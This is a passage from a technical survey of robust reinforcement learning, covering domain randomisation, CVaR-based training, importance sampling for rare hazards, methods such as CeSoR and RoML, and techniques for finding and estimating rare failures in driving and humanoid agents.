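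Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this on a hopper whose mass and friction were far from the values the initial distribution favoured. After 5 episodes on the target, the policy could hop without falling, and after 11 it performed well. Ordinary training from scratch would have needed more than 20,000 target episodes. These counts exclude the many simulated episodes the method also used, and the target was itself a simulation.

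A few episodes can reveal a robot's mass, but they are unlikely to include a rare event. Bayes' rule also can't raise a level's probability from zero, since it multiplies by the old probability. In this experiment the initial distribution was Gaussian, which gives every value at least a tiny probability.

### Predicting the worst levels instead of running them all

At α = 0.1, EPOpt discards 216 of its 240 episodes. Narayanaswami, Sudarsanam and Ravindran (2019), in *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search*, reduced this waste by predicting which levels would give low returns. In one version, their program runs 30 exploratory episodes and fits a polynomial to predict the return from mass and friction. It then draws 300 levels and runs only the 30 with the lowest predicted returns. This takes 60 episodes instead of 240, and the policies performed about as well as those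 from EPOpt.

The predictions were good on average but sometimes far off. Ideally, the best of the chosen levels would be at the 10th percentile of returns. In a test on the hopper with only torso mass varying, the best chosen level was at the 12th percentile in the median, but in one batch it was at the 48th. With 15 exploratory and 15 training episodes, the hopper became unstable in part of the range.

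The fourth-degree polynomial has 5 terms for one property and 15 for two. For the 25 simulator parameters in the heating and cooling study *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it would have 23,751 terms. More recent methods therefore use neural networks to predict difficulty.

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Fast and Robust* that when prediction takes little compute, the program can consider more candidates, but the more it considers, the more its choices cluster around the single hardest point, and the agent neglects the rest of the range. On one walking task, performance collapsed when an earlier method chose from eight times as many candidates as it needed. Qu and colleagues added a bonus for choosing candidates that are far apart, which let them choose from 64 times as many.

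*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different error. The predictor learns how hard each level was for the old policy, but the program uses it to choose levels for the updated policy, which may have different weaknesses. The paper's predictor is instead trained to forecast difficulty one update ahead. The table gives average returns on the worst tenth of test levels. The second column is for a method that, like EPOpt, runs the levels and then keeps the worst.

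| Task | Train on all levels | Run, then keep the worst | Predict the worst one update ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVel | −209.9 | −195.5 | −180.2 |
| Walker2dVel | −34.2 | −26.0 | −1.5 |
| ReacherPos | −31.1 | −26.5 | −27.8 |
| LunarLander | 185.5 | 96.8 | 265.8 |
| ErgoReacher | 70.1 | 72.9 | 78.3 |

Keeping the worst levels after running them helped a little on four tasks but seemed to hurt performance on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. The size of that loss is uncertain because the standard errors there were over 30 points for each of the first two methods. Qu and colleagues saw the same weakness and suggest that the method explores too few levels. Predicting the worst levels did better than training on all levels in every task, and on Walker2dVel it added only 8 percent to the running time, compared with 34 percent for running the levels first.

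Discarding good episodes also makes the policy learn less from success, a problem known as blindness to success. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) reports this problem for two methods that trained a four-legged robot on the worst quarter of returns.

A related effect appears in planning, where a program compares possible actions in simulation before each move. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (Esteban, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner that pushes a T-shaped block into place. Judging each plan by its worst result across the randomised simulators generally gave the worst performance, and adding simulators made it worse still. In the paper's example, one plan has penalties of 1, 8 and 9 in three simulators, and another has a penalty of 4 in all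 three. Judging by the worst result favours the second plan, but the first may be the one that gets the block moving. The study was preliminary and covered a single task, with 20 trials per setting.

Domain randomisation has also spread to language models. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trains tool-using models on examples with noisy text, failed calls to other programs, and irrelevant tools. Wen and colleagues used their predictor to select arithmetic puzzles for training, which raised accuracy on the harder set from 51.1 percent with random selection to 55.7 percent. They selected puzzles of medium difficulty instead of the ones the model did worst on, because a puzzle that the model never solves gives it no correct attempts to learn from.

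### Choosing the range

A person usually sets the level distribution. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026), for example, takes its randomisation settings from an earlier paper. Ranges that are too wide or too narrow can both hurt performance. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid's error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.20 metres per second with carefully chosen ranges, 0.27 with wider ones and 0.35 with narrower ones. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that wide ranges can also produce implausible combinations of settings, from which the agent learns the wrong lessons.

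Mozifian and colleagues let the program learn the range. It starts with a deliberately wide distribution p(z) over levels z and adjusts a second distribution, p_φ(z), to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\left[J_z(\pi)\log p_\phi(z)\right] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p \,\|\, p_\phi\right)$$

where J_z(π) is the policy's return on level z. The first term shifts probability towards levels with high returns. The second penalises departures from the wide distribution, which keeps p_φ from shrinking to a few easy levels, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

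The hopper's torso size initially ranged from −0.1 to 0.2, which includes impossible negative sizes, and this range shrank to between 0.0015 and 0.09. The friction range still included values down to −3, which no real floor has, so the method selects for high returns and not for realism. Combining the method with EPOpt's training on the worst 10 of 100 widened the torso range to about 0.14, because the policy got better on hard levels. The combination also reached returns above 3000 in about half as many rounds of training as EPOpt with a fixed range.

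OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) instead starts training in one simulator calibrated to the physical hand. The program repeatedly holds one property at the edge of its range and measures the agent's performance there. It widens the range if the agent does well and narrows it if the agent does badly. People still chose the properties, and they added disturbances from random neural networks to stand in for physical effects that the simulator lacked.

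With both methods, the range may exclude the hazards that matter for training, because returns alone don't distinguish a level that the agent can't yet handle from an impossible one.

*Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this concern. Its learned distribution can take irregular shapes, and in all six simulated tasks, policies trained on it succeeded on a larger share of the full range than those trained with uniform randomisation. But in the worst tenth of cases, they did better on only three tasks. On the simulated humanoid, their return in the worst tenth was 377, compared with 657 for uniform randomisation. A physical robot inserted a gear in 9 of 10 attempts with the learned distribution and 6 of 10 with uniform randomisation. This is encouraging, but there were too few attempts to be sure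 of a difference.

### Values outside the range

In Rajeswaran and colleagues' level distribution, about 1.4 percent of hoppers have a torso mass between 8.7 and 9, which is three or four per batch of 240. If the policy fails on all of them, training on only the worst tenth of the batch raises their share to about 14 percent. No batch includes a hopper with a torso mass of 12, so this selection can't add one to the training data.

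A smaller α doesn't help either, because CVaR only reweights cases that training can already sample. Suppose two simulators are identical except that in one the hopper's leg snaps whenever its torso mass exceeds 9, a mass never sampled in training. With the same random seed, training produces the same episodes, returns, worst tenth and policy in both, and gives no reward for protecting the leg.

Ordinary domain randomisation can produce an unsafe policy even when its range of simulators fits reality closely. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real system, yet the resulting policy breaks a safety limit in reality, whatever distribution the levels are drawn from.

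Any benefit outside the training range has to come from the policy's ability to generalise. Qu and colleagues trained LunarLander agents on engine strengths from 4 to 20 and tested them on strengths from 1 to 4 and from 20 to 23. Their method lost less performance than the alternatives, including training on all levels. This was especially true with the weak engines, which were the hardest test. The hardest training levels were probably those with strengths just above 4, so selecting hard levels would have concentrated training next to the weak-engine test range.

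## How can rare events be sampled often and still be weighted correctly?

EPOpt gives hard levels more influence, but only if they happen to be in the batch. In a simulator, engineers can make them appear more often. For example, a hazard that normally occurs once in 10,000 episodes can be made to occur in one training episode out of five. An agent trained on those episodes without any correction would learn to behave as if the hazard were common, and might become too cautious to be useful. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving every over-sampled episode a proportionally smaller weight.

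### The importance weight

Let p(x) be the true probability of a level x, and q(x) the probability with which the program draws it in training. Let f(x) be the quantity to average, such as the return on that level or its contribution to the policy gradient. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[f]=\sum_x p(x)\,f(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q}[\,w f\,],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

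The ratio w is the *importance weight*. The program draws levels from q, multiplies each result by its weight, and gets an estimate that is correct on average for the true distribution p.

If a hazard has a true probability of 1 in 10,000 but is sampled in 20 percent of episodes, each hazardous episode has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, and each ordinary episode has a weight of 0.9999/0.8, or about 1.25. Suppose the hazard causes a loss of a million points and ordinary episodes cause none. The true expected loss is then 100 points per episode. When the hazard is sampled at its true rate, 1,000 episodes have a 90 percent chance of containing no hazard, which gives an estimated loss of zero. If they contain one, the estimate is 1,000. At the 20 percent rate, about 200 of the 1,000 episodes contain the hazard, and each adds half a point to the estimate. If 213 contain it by chance, the estimate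 is 106.5.

The relative standard errors are

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.9999}{0.1}}\approx 316\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{nq}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8}{200}}\approx 6\%$$

Ordinary sampling would need about 2.5 million episodes to reach the same 6 percent.

Sampling the hazard more often makes estimates of everything else less accurate, because fewer episodes are ordinary. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted episodes that would give the same precision. Here it is about 800, so the program loses a fifth of its data on ordinary driving but gets 2,000 times as much on the hazard.

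### Hazards that the sampler never draws

The derivation divides by q(x), so it works only if q(x) > 0 wherever p(x) > 0. This is the *support condition*. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) states this condition for auditors who evaluate one policy using episodes collected under other policies.

Suppose a programmer's mistake sets q to zero for the hazard in the example. The program never draws the hazard, so its term disappears from the sum. Every batch gives an estimated loss of zero with a standard error of zero, and running more episodes makes the answer look more certain. The only sign of the mistake is that the weights average 0.9999 instead of 1. In a realistic simulator, the weights vary so much between batches that nobody would notice this difference.

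A sampling rate that is merely too low does almost as much harm. If q is one in a million, the hazard has a weight of 100, but 1,000 episodes have only a 0.1 percent chance of including it. So the estimate is far too low in nearly every set of 1,000 episodes, even though it is correct on average.

A simple safeguard is to draw a fixed share of levels from a distribution that covers all of them. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses such a mixture to measure the failure rate of a Go2, a four-legged robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 episodes. Ordinary sampling would take about 280,000 episodes to produce 100 failures.

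If the training distribution gives a hazard probability zero and the sampler draws it anyway with probability q, the correct weight is 0/q = 0, and the hazard has no effect on the agent. Importance sampling therefore works for rare hazards, but not for hazards that are expressible but have zero probability under the training distribution. To train on such a hazard, the designer first has to decide how probable it should be.

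### Learning how often to sample a known event

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) studies hazards that occur independently of what the agent does, such as a gust of wind or a broken network link. The simulator follows its normal rules with probability 1 − ε and a rare-event rule with probability ε. The program samples the rare event at a higher rate ε̂. To correct for this, it weights each sample by ε/ε̂ when the event occurs and by (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) when it does not.

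The program also learns the rate ε̂ at which it samples the rare event, setting it to the event's share of the expected return. If breakdowns account for half of the expected return, half of the samples should be breakdowns. The rate stays between δ and 1 − δ for some small δ, so the support condition holds.

Frank and colleagues tested their program mainly on a telecommunications network joining ten cities with nine links, where any broken link cut some cities off. Each link failed about once in four years. They put the daily chance of at least one failure at 0.9 percent, although nine links failing at that rate would give 0.6 percent. Their program raised the daily chance to 15.5 percent, as if each link failed every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while estimates from ordinary sampling fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same figure. However,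 the program only evaluated a fixed policy, and it had to be given both the event that mattered and its true probability.

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) removed the first two of these restrictions. After each simulated episode, the algorithm makes a weighted policy gradient update, then adjusts the sampling distribution to reduce the variance of that gradient. Ciosek and Whiteson tested it on mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In 1 percent of episodes, they shifted the landscape and multiplied all penalties by 1,000.

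An ordinary policy gradient improved only on the normal episodes, which made up nearly all its data but contributed little to the expected penalty. OFFER came to sample the rare event in about 80 percent of episodes when the agent had separate parameters for it, and in about 90 percent when the agent couldn't tell which kind of episode it was in. These rates are close to what Frank and colleagues' rule would imply, since the rare event accounts for 10/(10 + 0.99), or 91 percent, of the expected penalty if the penalties are otherwise alike.

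In a harder version, the rare event occurred only when two triggers coincided, and two other settings made the car slip or jitter. OFFER raised the probability of both triggers without any prior information about which settings mattered. Ciosek and Whiteson also proved that the policy converges to a local optimum under several technical conditions, including that the sampling distribution is non-zero everywhere. Under these conditions, a poor sampling distribution only slows learning.

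### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* is a more general way to find dangerous levels. It repeatedly shifts the level distribution towards the levels that gave the worst returns. The engineer chooses a family of distributions D_φ, where φ might be a mean or a probability and φ₀ gives the true distribution. The engineer also sets a target return, at or below which an episode counts as bad. The program then repeats four steps:

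1. Draw N levels from D_φ, starting with φ = φ₀, and run an episode on each.
2. Compute each level's weight, w = D_φ₀(x)/D_φ(x).
3. Find the return that separates the worst fraction β of the batch from the rest, and use either that return or the target as the cut-off, whichever is higher.
4. Set φ to the value that maximises the sum of w·log D_φ(x) over all levels whose returns are at or below the cut-off.

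Step 4 fits the sampling distribution to the bad levels. For a Gaussian, this means setting its mean and variance to the weighted mean and variance of those levels. The weights account for how likely each level is under the true distribution. Without them, each round would amplify the previous round's shift away from the true distribution.

The moving cut-off matters because a batch of 400 contains only about 4 episodes from the worst 1 percent, too few for a reliable fit. With β = 0.2, the program starts from the worst 80 instead. If every round reached the worst fifth of the previous one, six rounds would reach the worst 1 in 10,000. Greenberg and colleagues expect roughly this progress, but there is no general proof of it. In a toy test with numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, they set the lowest tenth as the target. Within two rounds, the average of the samples fell from 0.5 to 0.05,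 the average of the target range.

This gradual search needs milder cases that indicate where the severe ones are. It can move from heavy torsos to very heavy ones even if the first batch has none of the heaviest. If a hazard is either present or absent, the search has no guidance until the hazard first occurs. Frank and colleagues avoided this problem by starting ε̂ at one half, which they could do only because they knew the event in advance.

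### Blindness to success

Greenberg and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to improve the standard CVaR algorithm of Tamar and colleagues. That algorithm wastes data and has a problem they call *blindness to success*. When an agent finds a good strategy by luck, its return is high, so the algorithm discards the episode it should learn from.

In one example, an agent in a maze loses one point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 points at the goal. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20 percent of episodes and charges a fee that averages 32 points. The expected fee is 6.4 points, which is less than the agent would lose by taking the extra steps on the long path. The long path therefore has a lower average return, but a higher average over the worst 5 percent of episodes.

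At the start of training, random movement took the agent down the short path in about 70 percent of episodes and down the long path in about 10 percent. The CVaR algorithm soon made the short path less likely, because encounters with the guard were among the worst results. By about the fifteenth batch, the agent took the long path in up to half of all episodes. None of these episodes was among the worst 5 percent, so the algorithm never learned to prefer the long path. In the episodes it did use, the agent avoided the guard but never reached the goal, and the return was always exactly −32.

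Training then stopped because when the lowest returns are all −32, the estimated quantile is also −32. No return falls below it, so no episode contributes to the update and the gradient is zero.

Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a *β-tail barrier* if the lowest fraction β of its returns are all equal. They proved that when β is larger than α, the chance that training escapes within the next n updates is at most

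$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

where N is the number of episodes per batch. With 400 episodes, α = 5 percent and β = 25 percent, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. In the maze the barrier covered as much as 90 percent of returns. Larger batches make the bound even smaller, because they make it less likely that a batch happens to contain unusually few of the low returns.

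The theorem requires returns to be exactly equal. If they differ even slightly, the gradient does not vanish and the agent can learn to avoid its worst results, but it still learns nothing from its best ones.

### How CeSoR combines soft risk with tilted sampling

An episode can go badly because of the conditions or because of the agent's actions. Greenberg and colleagues wanted to train on bad conditions while keeping the episodes in which the agent handled them well. Their algorithm, CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk), has two main parts.

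The *soft-risk schedule* starts with all episodes and narrows gradually to the worst ones. At update m out of M, the algorithm uses the worst fraction

$$\alpha'=\max\left(\alpha,\;1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{\rho M}\right)$$

with ρ = 0.8. In the maze, training lasted 250 updates with α = 5 percent. At update 100 the algorithm used the worst 52.5 percent of episodes, and from update 200 onwards it used the worst 5 percent. Successful episodes therefore affect the policy early on, when the agent still needs to discover the long path.

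The *tilted sampler* uses the cross-entropy method to make dangerous levels more common. Here it controls the guard's probability and average fee, which the agent can't observe. The standard method targets a fixed set of bad levels, but a learning agent's weaknesses change, so CeSoR draws 20 percent of each batch (80 of 400 episodes) from the original distribution. If these *reference samples* reveal a new weakness, the sampler can shift towards it. CeSoR also uses them to estimate the return quantile.

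The policy update is then proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[R_i\le\hat q\,]\,(R_i-\hat q\,)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau_i)$$

Here R_i is the return of episode i, q̂ is the estimated α′-quantile, and the last factor is the direction that makes that episode's actions more likely. The weight w_i is 1 for a reference sample and D_φ₀/D_φ for a tilted one. Greenberg and colleagues proved that drawing every episode from the true worst fraction α would cut the gradient's variance to at most α times its former value, which is at least a twentyfold reduction when α is 5 percent. No practical sampler matches that tail exactly, so the real gain is smaller.

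Two details make the weighting less exact than the theory. With α at 1 percent and only 80 reference samples, the quantile estimate is the lowest of the 80 returns, which is noisy. CeSoR also *clips* the weights, raising any below 1/5 to 1/5 and lowering any above 5 to 5, so that no single episode dominates the update. For the hazard with probability 1 in 10,000, clipping would raise the weight from 0.0005 to 0.2, and the agent would train as if the hazard struck in 4 percent of episodes. That errs on the side of caution, but the result no longer corresponds to the chosen α.

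Clipping may also explain part of CeSoR's success. Greenberg and colleagues argue that the tilted sampler keeps the agent cautious early in training, when the soft-risk schedule would otherwise make it less cautious. But exact weights would restore the guard's true frequency, so the sampler would reduce noise in the gradient without changing its expected direction, which favours the short path at that stage. Clipped weights leave guards that impose large penalties over-represented, which pushes the agent towards the long path.

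### Results in the maze, on the road and in the server room

In the maze, the three main methods gave these returns:

| Method | Average return | Average over the worst 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

Greenberg and colleagues also tested CeSoR with each part removed. With only the tilted sampler, it failed in the same way as the standard CVaR algorithm. With only the soft-risk schedule, the agent learned from long-path episodes but still preferred the short path. By the time α′ was low enough to penalise meeting the guard, the agent no longer tried the long path at all. In the full version, the sampler drew high fees until the agent learned to avoid the guard. The fee then no longer affected the return, so the sampler drifted back to the original distribution.

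In the driving test, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely for 30 seconds without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car chose a random action, with a 0.002 probability of an emergency brake. The agent observed the leading car with a 0.7-second delay. With α at 1 percent, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28 percent lower than the baselines'. Its agent kept a longer distance, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare collisions that the ordinary agent had. The standard CVaR agent drove so poorly that it did worse than the ordinary agent even in the worst 1 percent of episodes.

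In the third test, agents allocated servers to user requests, with a sudden peak in demand once every 72 one-hour episodes on average. New servers took two minutes to start. Here half of each batch consisted of reference samples. CeSoR normally ran five servers and added more during a peak. The standard CVaR agent ran eight all the time, and the ordinary agent normally ran four. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 17 percent below the standard CVaR agent's and 44 percent below the ordinary agent's, while its average cost was only 7 percent above the ordinary agent's. In the driving and server tests, removing either part of CeSoR worsened both the average and the CVaR.

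These are substantial gains, but the hazards were not very rare. An emergency brake occurs in about 4 percent of driving episodes, so an ordinary batch of 400 contains about 16. A batch of the same size in the other tasks would contain about 80 mazes with a guard, or 5 or 6 full-length episodes with a peak in demand. CeSoR made better use of hazards that ordinary training already included. The experiments don't show that it could find a yes-or-no hazard that occurs once in 100,000 episodes, which the first few batches would almost certainly lack.

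### RoML and tilted sampling over tasks

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik et al., 2023) applies the same sampler to *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns to adapt quickly to new tasks. Each task is a level, such as a robot with a certain body mass, and the agent usually gets several episodes on it. The objective is the average return over the worst fraction α of tasks rather than episodes.

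Policy gradient algorithms normally subtract a baseline from each return to reduce noise. In ordinary CVaR training, any baseline other than the return quantile biases the gradient, because changing the policy also changes the probability of the episodes in the tail. CVaR over tasks avoids this problem because the policy can't change how often a task comes up. The paper proves that it allows any baseline that doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so engineers can use modern algorithms that learn the baseline with a neural network.

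RoML (Robust Meta RL) uses the cross-entropy method to shift the task distribution toward harder tasks, and trains on every task it draws. It uses importance weights to update the sampler but not the policy. The policy update doesn't need them because, if the sampler draws only from the worst 5 percent of tasks, a plain average over its samples estimates the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at that level.

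In simulated robot tasks, RoML improved the CVaR return over its baseline in all 18 comparisons, although some differences were well within the noise. For a running robot with varying body mass, the CVaR return, measured over the worst 5 percent of tasks, rose from 1072 to 1259. The average return improved slightly in 5 of the 18 comparisons. Running all tasks and training only on the worst ones failed on the same robot, with a CVaR return of 38, possibly because it left too little data in each batch.

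The sampler has to keep adapting. A simpler version ran 100 tasks at the start, stored the worst five, and trained on those from then on. The table shows CVaR returns for a running robot. In the last three rows, ten physical properties varied at once, with a different set of ten in each row.

| Varying properties | No tilting | Fixed list of worst tasks | RoML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, head size and damping | 835 | 839 | 935 |
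| Ten properties, set a | 1126 | 1056 | 1227 |
| Ten properties, set b | 1536 | 1340 | 1697 |
| Ten properties, set c | 988 | 978 | 999 |

### Alternatives that leave the conditions alone

More recent methods address blindness to success without changing the conditions. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) argues that soft risk can leave an agent stuck on the strategy with the best average if the cautious strategy is very different. Its algorithm keeps every episode but lowers any return above a cap to the cap. In the guarded maze, an agent would then still score better by taking the long path than by never arriving, but it would gain nothing extra from a lucky trip down the short path.

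They proved that this gives the CVaR-optimal policy if the cap equals the α-quantile of that policy's returns. Nobody knows this value in advance, so the algorithm moves the cap gradually towards the current policy's quantile. It also keeps the cap slightly above the return for doing nothing, because a lower cap could make the gradient vanish again.

CVaR is the average of all return quantiles below α, and an agent can learn to improve a quantile from every episode, good or bad. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) therefore adds a quantile term to the usual CVaR gradient. In the paper's experiments, this method needed far fewer episodes to learn than the standard CVaR algorithm.

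Both methods work where nobody can set the conditions, which CeSoR requires. But they don't make hazards any more frequent.

### What the trainer has to know and control

Developers can sometimes control the conditions without a simulator. Greenberg and colleagues give the example of a company that collects driving data and sends its cars out more often at dangerous hours. The company still can't control whether a child runs into the road.

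The weights also require the true probability p. If an engineer believes a hazard occurs once in 100,000 episodes but it actually occurs once in 10,000, its weight is ten times too small, and sampling it more often doesn't correct the error. Importance sampling gives the right answer for the distribution the engineer specified, so the simulated roundabout that underestimates collisions would still underestimate them.

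The chosen family of distributions limits which levels the sampler can favour. For many robot properties, RoML used a family that can tilt towards low values or high values but not both. If a robot fails when it is either very light or very heavy, the sampler can favour only one of the two. In the server test, the family set the same probability of a peak at every moment. Greenberg and colleagues wanted most episodes to have exactly one peak, but if the probability is high enough to give one per episode on average, 37 percent of episodes have none and 26 percent have two or more. CeSoR still did well there with its usual settings, but the sampler failed when they raised β to 0.3.

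Weights are hardest to manage when the program changes the probabilities of many decisions in one episode, because the episode's weight is the product of the weights of all its decisions. If the program raises the leading car's chance of an emergency brake from 0.002 to 0.1 per decision, 400 weighted episodes of 20 decisions each estimate anything unrelated to braking about as precisely as 53 ordinary ones. With 200 decisions per episode, it would take about 640 million weighted episodes to match a single ordinary one.

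Engineers usually accept some bias to limit the spread of the weights. Besides clipping, they can raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Taking the square root would turn the weight of 0.0005 into about 0.022, which is 45 times too large. They can also divide p by a mixture of p and q instead of by q alone. If p makes up 20 percent of the mixture, no weight can exceed 5.

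Large networks may weaken the correction further. *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026) notes that importance weights have little effect on very large models after the early stages of training, because such models can fit every example whatever its weight. That finding is about networks trained to copy known answers, and it may not apply to policy gradients, where the agent keeps generating new episodes.

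Importance weighting can still work for long sequences if the sampling distribution is good enough. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the importance weights multiply in the same way. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained a second language model to produce rare outputs more often, then used importance weights to estimate how often the original model would produce them. They tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the settings that were easiest to verify, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for the same amount of computation. They did not train the original model to avoid these events.

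## How are failures found in an agent that almost never fails?

The cross-entropy method needs milder failures to guide it towards severe ones, but a humanoid has no milder failures because it either falls or stays up. Uesato and colleagues tested a humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They estimate that fitting a sampler to its falls would take significantly more than the 300,000 episodes used to train the agent.

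### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Agents usually fail much more often early in training than at the end. Uesato and colleagues use those earlier failures to train a *failure predictor*, a neural network f that estimates the probability that the agent fails on a given level, meaning a track or a starting pose. During training, the program records each level and whether the agent failed there. It also records two numbers that describe the current version of the agent, which are how far training had progressed and how much random noise the algorithm was adding to the agent's actions to make it explore. The predictor learns from the last 150,000 training episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid, which leaves out the earliest stage, when the agent fails very frequently.

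To see why this can work, suppose the failure probability is a product, f(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of level x and h(θ) is the fragility of version θ. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, the same number of episodes gives 100 times as many failures to learn g from. There are too few late failures to learn h accurately for the final agent, but an error in h multiplies every prediction for that agent by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of levels.

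The program draws a set of random levels, 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid, and runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted failure probability. It repeats this with a new set each time until the agent fails. If the predictor were perfect, it would be faster to run the agent repeatedly on the single level where it is most likely to fail, but because the predictor is imperfect, the level it picks out might be safe. The table gives medians over five agents per task.

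| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes with the predictor | Saving in episodes | Saving in time, including training the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold | 27-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold | 61-fold |

For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall. The search with the predictor took 6 minutes, after 70 minutes of training the predictor.

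A simpler adversary reruns the levels on which the agent failed during training. On the humanoid, it needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, and for one of the five agents it found none. That agent had learned to handle the poses it had failed from in training but still fell from others.

### Estimating how often the agent fails

A single failure proves that an agent can fail, but not how often it does. To estimate the rate, the program again uses importance weights, and someone has to choose the distribution q from which it draws levels. It may seem natural to draw each level in proportion to its true probability p(x) times its predicted failure probability. Uesato and colleagues prove that the square root of the failure probability is better:

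$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

Each failure adds its weight p(x)/q(x) to the estimate, so the noise depends on the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x) over all levels. This choice of q minimizes that sum.

Suppose two starting poses are equally common, and the agent falls from one in 1 percent of episodes and from the other in 0.01 percent. The first pose is 100 times as dangerous, but the program should try it only 10 times as often, because 10 is the square root of 100. If it tried the first pose 100 times as often, each fall from the second would carry a weight of about 50, and the estimate would be exactly as noisy as under random testing. The square root matters only because the same pose sometimes leads to a fall and sometimes doesn't. If the pose fully determined the outcome, the probability of a fall would always be 0 or 1, and taking its square root would change nothing.

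Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence. Random testing needed 11,000 episodes for driving and 510,000 for the humanoid. Their method needed 750 and 15,000, or 14 and 34 times fewer. These savings are much smaller than those in the search for a single failure because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure rather than just one.

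The estimates also help engineers choose between agents. Of the 50 humanoid snapshots described earlier, 36 never fell during random testing, so that testing could not rank them. With the predictor, Uesato and colleagues could select a snapshot more than three times as reliable.

### When earlier failures mislead

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. Suppose early humanoids fell mostly from poses with one foot off the ground, while the finished one falls only from deep crouches. The predictor would then direct the search to the wrong poses. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient in such cases.

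The predictor did not seem to overlook a large group of failures in the experiments. Separate tests measured the true failure rates, using 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, and the predictor's estimates converged to those rates. If it had overlooked many failures, the estimates would have been too low. But this check takes far more episodes than the random testing that the method is meant to replace, so engineers who need the method can't normally run it.

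Two other safeguards take less effort. The humanoid predictor compares each pose with the 32 most similar recorded poses and gives a higher failure probability when none of them is close. Engineers can also run random tests alongside the predictor and use the random tests' result if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it helps only with failures common enough for random tests to find.

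The search also draws all its levels from the original distribution, so it can't find hazards that have zero probability under it. And it chooses only the conditions at the start of an episode, which is a serious limit in traffic, where a crash may depend on what another driver does half a minute later.

### Steering the environment at every step

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a method, *adaptive stress testing*, in which a reinforcement learning program chooses what the environment does at each step, such as how a pedestrian moves. The simulator then returns the likelihood of that choice and whether a failure has occurred. The program's reward depends on both, so it searches for the most likely route to a failure.

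*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports using the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. The search found several categories of near collisions, and the results contributed to the system's certification. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars, where deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, and found them more efficiently.

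The search can still miss the failures of a well-designed agent. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out that the search program, which is rewarded for likely actions, may learn to take only those and never find a failure. Engineers often add a hint, such as a reward for bringing the car and the pedestrian closer together, but a good hint may be hard to construct. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used go-explore, an algorithm that returns to promising situations it has reached and explores from there. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, it found failures without a hint in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

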